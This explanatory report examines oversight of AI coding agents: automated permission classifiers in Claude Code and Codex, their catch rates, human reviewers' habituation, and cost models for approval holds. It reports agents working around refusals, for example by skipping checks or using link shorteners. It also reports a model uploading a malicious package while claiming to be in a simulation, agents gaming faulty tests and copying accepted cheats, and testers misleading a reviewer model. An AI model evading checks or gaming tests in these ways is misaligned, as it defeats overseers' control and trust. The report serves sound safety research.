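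The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could have planted instructions in a file or web page. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

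Under this design, when the agent in the migration proposes to delete the old tables, the classifier receives the deletion command but not the customer counts that would show whether the new tables are complete. It can therefore check whether the user asked for the deletion, but not whether the data are ready for it. A developer can fill this gap by writing an add-on that passes selected results to the classifier.

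By default, the classifier blocks production migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage, grants of access rights and many other actions. A clear instruction from the user can permit many of these. Users can also set limits in conversation. If the head of the database team tells the agent to wait for a review before deleting anything, the classifier should block deletions until a later message lifts the limit. But Claude Code shortens the record of a long session, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed deny rule.

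Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can also add deny rules to their central settings. These rules take effect before the classifier runs, and Anthropic says nobody can override them. A developer's own exceptions can override the company's softer block rules.

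After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user to approve actions by hand. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the session total.

An agent running overnight may have nobody to ask when an action is blocked. In the original design, Claude Code ended the run in that case. Under the newer rule in the user guide, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. An agent that could not delete the old tables during a migration might then email customers that the migration was complete, if the classifier allowed the email.

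### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in late April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. A separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. The table compares the design described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* with auto mode.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
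| Actions under review | Those that no fixed rule settles, apart from reads and edits in the working folder | Those that need permission to leave the sandbox |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Withheld | Included |
| The agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
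| At the limit | Returns to manual approval, or keeps working if nobody is there | Interrupts the agent and ends its current turn |

Codex's reviewer could therefore take the customer counts into account. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. But it is more exposed to misleading text from the agent or a file. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

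In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

### How often the classifier is wrong

A check can fail by letting a dangerous action through or by stopping a safe one (a false stop). Anthropic measured false stops on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the check stops, on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted.

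The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The full system therefore caught 83% of dangerous actions, though with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In the migration, a classifier could similarly mistake an instruction to "finish everything tonight" for permission to delete the old tables. Auto-review caught 90.3% of such overreaching actions in OpenAI's test, but the test used artificial cases, so the rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

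Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, since Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the ones it knew.

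Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The test shows little about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

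The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about what a checker adds. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for part of the difference. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon after the test.

Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. Two were the mass shutdown and the attempt to take full control of a cloud account. In the third, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier can evidently stop serious mistakes, but these examples don't show how many it missed.

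Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in its own trial. The live run and the deletions in the migration are changes of this kind, so a fixed rule could require a person's approval for them and leave the classifier to check the rest.

### Do people keep watching when they stop approving?

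This view depends on people stepping in when something goes wrong. The main evidence is a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published on 18 February 2026. The study compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, counting the sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval and the turns in which the user interrupted. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops.

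Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed.

But The Decoder, an AI news site, comments that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The difference is four turns in every hundred, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These percentages don't measure how often someone noticed a danger in time.

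The study also predates auto mode, so the users who approved everything automatically did so without its classifier. People may watch less closely once they believe an automated check is in place. Anthropic adds that software development is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the result before releasing it.

Agents can raise exceptions themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking, so it may weaken one of the safeguards the study found.

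### Can the checker share the agent's mistakes?

Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. The agent and its checker therefore come from the same developer and were probably trained on much of the same data, so both could miss the script's postcode error.

A checker can also repeat the agent's mistake. During security exercises that a partner built for Anthropic, a configuration error left Claude models connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

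In September 2026 Anthropic reported how its newer monitors would have handled the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that read the model's reasoning treated the claim about the simulation as true and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The auto mode classifiers, which do not receive the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the classifiers, although three incidents are too few to estimate a catch rate.

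Using the same model for both jobs does not always produce the same fault, however. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report an impossible task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

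In one experiment, both the workers and the reviewer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model that sometimes cheats as a worker can still recognise cheating when its job is to find it. But each cheat broke a written rule and was visible in the code. A reviewer may be much worse at catching a false assumption about the data if it makes the same assumption as the worker.

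The rejected cheats also stayed in a record that other agents could read. Of the 172 agents that saw one, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 then cheated. It is hard to know how many would have cheated anyway, because the rate among agents that had seen no cheat differed between setups. In one, 4 of 68 cheated. In another, where the instructions added that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 did.

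An automated check that accepts bad work can lead other agents to copy it. When the record labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. After the same warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

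The rates varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

Suppose the company gives each of the 12 customer tables to a different agent, and a program accepts a table once it has as many rows as the old table. If one agent adds blank rows to reach that count, the program will accept the table and other agents may copy the trick. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The company could therefore hide the comparison of individual customer numbers from the agents and run it before marking any table as finished.

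This kind of checker also offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

### What the agent does after a refusal

When an agent is refused, it may look for another way to do the same thing. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent trying to release software failed a preliminary check, then tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool and worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

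Both companies instruct the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

Repeated attempts still increase the risk. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three dangerous actions has about a 43% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the attempts would probably resemble one another, so a classifier that caught the first would be more likely to catch the others, and the chance would be lower.

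A stricter system would stop the run the first time it blocks an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one the company built for its own tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

This would disrupt everyday work. If the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of tool calls, there would be a slightly more than even chance of at least one false stop in the migration's 190 calls. The company could apply the strict rule only to the deletions and the email, and let the agent look for alternatives when the check stops any other call.

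### Staying good at stepping in

People who rarely intervene may become worse at it. The exceptions that reach them are also likely to be difficult, since the agent and the classifier have already handled the easy cases. If auto mode pauses after three blocks during the live run, the head of the database team may have only a few minutes to understand what the agent has been doing for hours.

There is little direct evidence on how working with agents affects people's judgement. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they have "more honed instincts", which would mean that working with agents builds skill. But it did not test anyone's judgement, and those users still got practice by interrupting about one turn in 11. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on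 their hardest tasks doubled. If that trend continues, people will get less practice as agents improve.

People can also mishandle an exception that software has correctly identified. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The company in the migration could similarly require anyone who overrules the classifier to check the commit criteria first and record the reason, as they would for a waiver.

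## Do human reviewers catch the dangerous step?

The choice between the three views depends partly on how often people refuse a dangerous step when an agent asks them to approve it.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest direct test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

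The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands.

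Testers did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Psychologists call this fading response to a repeated signal habituation. Some of the drop may have another cause. Anthropic did not report whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one, so people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

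Habituation also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Under the broad approval rule, the first request to delete an old table in the customer migration would be the 26th prompt. A reviewer might well approve it, but these results suggest that the same reviewer might also have approved it if it had been the third prompt.

### How far the result carries

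The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. Someone guarding a live customer database would probably check commands more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and the planted command was meant to be obvious.

The experiment tested only how people respond to a prompt about a single command, not whether they catch a fault in a plan, a finished piece of work or a list of commit criteria. Anthropic also gave no figure for how often the testers refused safe commands, which matters because a person who refuses every command would catch every dangerous one.

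The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

People did much better in a study with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

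Each of Yan's prompts described the action in ordinary language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, and the study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get used to harmless requests. Participants may also have approved some actions because they liked them. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The 59.6% therefore partly reflects personal preference, which wouldn't lead anyone to approve the kind of command that Anthropic planted.

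Yan also tested whether people decide better when software filters the prompts. For a second group, a model allowed eight necessary actions itself and sent participants the other ten actions, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts, though a cut to ten is a small change.

### What users do with prompts at work

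In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. About 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

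In the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports fell into both groups. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but a user who accepts it approves whatever code is in that file. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports don't show how often prompts work.

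Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their experience than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

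Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the increase in approvals and decrease in comments. But they did not measure code quality, and developers updated the agents during the study, so better code could also explain the pattern.

### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

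Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, the share with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode is no safer. The result still counts against the idea that the testers failed only because nothing was at stake.

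### Do people read plans more closely?

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. People may examine plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

Two competent engineers can reasonably prefer different plans, because a plan sets out the scope, order and method of the work. A command that lists the files in a folder involves no such choices. A user may also reject a sound plan just to add a detail. The rejection rate for plans could therefore be 39% even if nobody ever noticed a dangerous error in one.

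Plans may be easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, finds that plans and before-and-after file comparisons give reviewers the most information, while single-line commands, the usual form of prompt, give them the least.

More information doesn't help, however, if it is at the wrong level of detail. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. The migration plan might sensibly say "write a conversion script for each table", but the fault that skips customers without a postcode does not exist until the agent writes the script.

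A sensible process can make a wrong result more convincing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of summarising finished work by Magentic-UI. The 12 participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

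To find out whether people scrutinise plans better, researchers would have to plant serious faults in some plans, then count how many of those faults reviewers found and how many sound plans they rejected.

### Confident reviewers miss defects too

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's finished code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

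The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" would have added little.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This doesn't prove that slower review catches more defects, since repairing a defect also takes time.

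An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty.

Feeling in control is also a poor guide to how much overreach people block. In Yan's third group, participants wrote their own rules in advance about spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about under these rules. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action, yet felt no less in control.

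### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Some dangers don't appear in the prompt, so careful reading won't reveal them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies cumulative violations, in which each step is permitted but the combination is forbidden. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is by contrast visible in the request itself.

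In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the totals-only rule.

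Software can track this by recording what each file came from. When the agent writes a file *z′* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits all of their recorded sources:

*L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)*

Here *L* is the set of a file's sources. The rule applies even if the agent copied nothing from one of the inputs, which can cause false alarms but keeps a sensitive source from disappearing from the record. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares this record with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

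The migration's postcode error follows the same pattern. The company permits each of the agent's steps, but together they break an instruction not to lose any customer records.

### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to test what reviewers need to see. Each volunteer used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The first three screens below show increasing amounts of information. The fourth shows the same facts as the third, but organized around the effect of the action.

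| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with a statement of consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

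For the invoices, the fourth screen showed that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the original instruction, which appeared on the same screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence, and the added benefit of the statement is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the statement.

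Better evidence takes longer to review. At these speeds, the 25 prompts under the migration's narrow rule would take about 14 minutes with the fullest screen and 7 minutes with the barest. Reviewers with the fullest screen also refused about one safe request in seven. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, because half the requests here were unsafe, which gave reviewers good reason to be suspicious.

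The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with one agent, blocking reduced the number of runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. When the record had gaps, blocking every "unknown" case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing.

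### What to show at a hold point

Before the agent deletes the old tables, the head of the database team might see the following, in this order:

- **Warning:** 4,112 customer numbers in the old tables are missing from the new ones.
- **Instruction:** "Move all customers to the new design. Do not lose any records."
- **Action:** the 12 deletion commands in full.
- **Consequence:** after the deletion, the records of those 4,112 customers will exist only in the backup.
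- **Evidence:** the result of each commit criterion, the missing customer numbers, the script that built the new tables and any check that did not run.
- **Way back:** when someone last restored the backup successfully, and how long it took.

The warning comes first because an agent can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes. The guide recommends showing hidden characters as codes, since they can disguise what a command does. It also recommends letting people refuse a flagged action, but not approve it, from a notification on a locked phone.

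The figures should come from the database, not the agent's summary. In one session run by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

Explaining how to undo an agent's action gives users information they already want. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the rules allowed it.

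*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that an agent complete a logical unit of work and show all the changes at once. The reviewer at the hold could then see that the same customers are missing from all 12 tables, which is easy to miss in 12 separate requests.

### When nearly every answer is "go"

Fixed holds reduce the number of decisions, but they don't guarantee that a larger share of those decisions will need a "no". If the agent works well, the head of the database team might approve dozens of migrations before one goes wrong.

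People often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found similar patterns in radiologists, airport screeners and novices. When targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than becoming less able to tell it from its surroundings.

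Unlike someone searching a picture, a reviewer checking a written criterion doesn't have to find anything if the screen shows 4,112 missing customers beside a limit of zero. The effect is more worrying for faults that no criterion covers, and those faults are the main reason to have a person at the hold point.

Planting test cases works better than forcing people to wait before answering, which did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in earlier experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 extra images that contained a target into a series of 250 real ones, and told people after each extra image that a target had been there. Participants then found more of the rare targets in the real images, but the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

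Airport security staff are trained and monitored partly with fake weapons projected into X-ray images of bags. A company could similarly run an occasional practice hold on a copy of its database, with some records missing or altered, and tell the reviewer afterwards what was wrong. It would have to vary the faults, or reviewers might learn to look only for missing customer records.

No study has tested a rare, well-prepared hold. Anthropic's testers judged single commands in a stream of prompts, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had good evidence but faced an unsafe request every other time. A better test would use people responsible for a real system, give them written criteria and time to investigate, and plant a fault in a small share of the holds. It would also have to be large, because if one hold in 50 contained a fault, 1,000 holds would give only 20 chances to see whether anyone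 caught it.

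## Calculating where a hold is worth its cost

A reviewer who misses most dangerous steps may still be worth having if the few they catch save enough money. Their value depends on how often the reviewed step goes wrong, how much damage a mistake does and how much each pause costs.

### A rule for one hold

The calculation needs six quantities:

- *q*: the chance that the step is wrong
- *d*: the catch rate
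- *L*: the loss if a wrong step goes ahead
- *c*: the cost of the review and the delay
- *f*: the false-stop rate, or the chance that the reviewer stops a safe step
- *w*: the cost of one false stop

Without a hold, the company's expected loss is *q × L*. With one, it pays *c* every time, still loses *q × (1 − d) × L* through the mistakes that the reviewer misses, and pays *(1 − q) × f × w* for false stops. The hold is therefore worth its cost when:

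*q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × w*

The figures in this example are invented. Deleting the old tables is a mistake in one migration out of 500 (*q* = 0.002), and a wrong deletion costs the company $200,000. A review costs $30. The reviewer stops one safe deletion in ten (*f* = 0.1), and each false stop costs $50.

The hold costs $30 + 0.998 × 0.1 × $50, or about $35. The expected loss without it is $400, so the reviewer has to catch at least 8.7% of wrong deletions for the hold to be worth its cost. At 13.6%, the overall rate for Anthropic's testers, the hold prevents an expected $54 in losses, $19 more than it costs. At 5%, their rate after 50 or more prompts, it prevents only $20, and the company loses an average of $15 on each hold.

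A slower, more thorough review can be better value. With the most detailed of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, volunteers caught about 76% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of safe ones. At those rates, each review would bring the company a benefit of $303, so it could spend almost $300 per review and still gain. The catch rate would probably be lower at work, where far fewer requests are unsafe, but even at half that rate a $140 review would be worth its cost.

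A quick look by a person saves little if a classifier has already checked the command. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those it missed. Those 6 are about 0.6% of all the dangerous commands, so the quick look would save about 0.6% of $400, or little more than $2. For the review to be worth $35, the person has to check information the classifier did not have, such as the comparison of customer numbers.

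A backup reduces *L*. If a tested backup works nine times in ten and a restore costs $5,000 in staff time and lost business, the average loss from a wrong deletion falls from $200,000 to $24,500. That saves the company $351 per migration, over six times as much as the hold saves at the testers' catch rate. The backup also cuts the hold's benefit to about $7, so a hurried approval would no longer be worth its cost, although a careful one might be.

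The rule also assumes that every path to the deletion passes through the hold.

### Why more holds can protect less

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but the testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic gave only those two figures. If the rate fell in a straight line, each prompt would lower it by about 0.24 percentage points. In the migration, the broad approval rule puts 25 prompts before the first deletion. Even if all 25 were for harmless actions, they would reduce the benefit of checking that deletion from $68 to $44.

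A company that runs many migrations may ask one person to review them all, and that person may read each request faster on a busy day. The table assumes that the catch rate falls along the same straight line, now as the day's total number of requests rises, and that every step is as dangerous as the deletion.

| Holds per day | Catch rate | Benefit of each hold | Net gain for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
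| 1 | 16.8% | $67 | $32 |
| 10 | 14.6% | $58 | $234 |
| 17 | 12.9% | $52 | $284 |
| 34 | 8.8% | $35 | $13 |
| 50 | 5.0% | $20 | −$750 |

With 50 holds a day, none of them is worthwhile, including those that would have been on a day with fewer holds. If the company has 50 such steps, it does best to hold 17 and let the other 33 go ahead unchecked. Real steps differ in danger, so it should start with those that have the highest expected loss, and the best number to hold would probably be lower than 17. The number would be higher if the testers' decline came partly from which people reached the fiftieth prompt.

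In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. Software scored 125 deliberately difficult actions for risk and sent the riskiest to this reviewer. When the reviewer could handle 50 reviews before tiring, the safest policy was to send 72% of the actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through. When the reviewer tired after ten reviews, the safest share to send was 64%.

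As Turan acknowledges, this result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it is not evidence that they do. The simulation also shows a weakness that an attacker could exploit. With a reviewer who tires after 25 requests, an attacker placed one malicious action after 50 routine ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, but never under one that sent 26%, because the reviewer had not yet tired.

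Older rules for factory inspection leave out fatigue and usually recommend checking everything or nothing. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives a rule from W. E. Deming, a pioneer of quality control: inspect every unit if the share of defective units exceeds the cost of inspecting one unit divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Applied to holds, the rule assumes that the hold catches every mistake and never stops a correct action. For the deletion, the threshold would be $30 divided by $200,000, or one mistake in about 6,700 migrations, so the rule would easily justify the hold.

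*The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* reaches a similar result for a production line with many stages. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at each stage, because if one inspection is worth its price, so is the next one like it. This reasoning no longer holds once each inspection makes the others worse.

Errors that spread can also make partial review the cheapest choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model in which *a* is the share of actions without review, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the basic harm expected from an unreviewed action. The number *β* sets how much the harm grows as more actions go unreviewed:

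*cost per action = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*

If *β* is zero, the best choice is again all or nothing. When errors spread and an agent's expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the best choice is to review roughly a fifth of its actions. When the harm exceeds the review cost, the best choice in the model is to review everything. But the model assumes that review removes all the harm and that reviewers never tire, so its review rates are probably too high for dangerous work.

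### Scheduling checks on work that can be redone

Between irreversible steps, a missed error mainly wastes time, because the agent can go back and repeat the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out in *When Should Users Check?* how to space checks to minimize this time.

They began by watching eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When people found an error, they usually followed the same four steps:

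1. **Confirm:** look at the current state and decide whether it is correct.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go back to the last state known to be correct and inspect each later one until the first error appears.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what went wrong.
4. **Redo:** have the agent repeat the faulty step and everything after it.

The model calculates the expected time for this routine. Let *T(i, j)* be the expected time to finish the task correctly if the user last confirmed the work after step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. Let *V(j)* be the shortest expected time from step *j* onward, given the best choice of later checks. Then:

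*T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σₘ F(m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]*

*P(i, j)* is the chance that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right. If they all are, the user only takes the time to confirm once, and the task continues from *j*. *F(m)* is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one, and the sum covers every step where that could happen. In each of those cases, the user diagnoses and corrects the error, the agent redoes the work, and planning starts again from the last correct step, *m* − 1. A computer solves the equation backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check.

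Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. They leave out the time for correcting because the user has to correct every error under any schedule. They report that after confirming step 1, the user should check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

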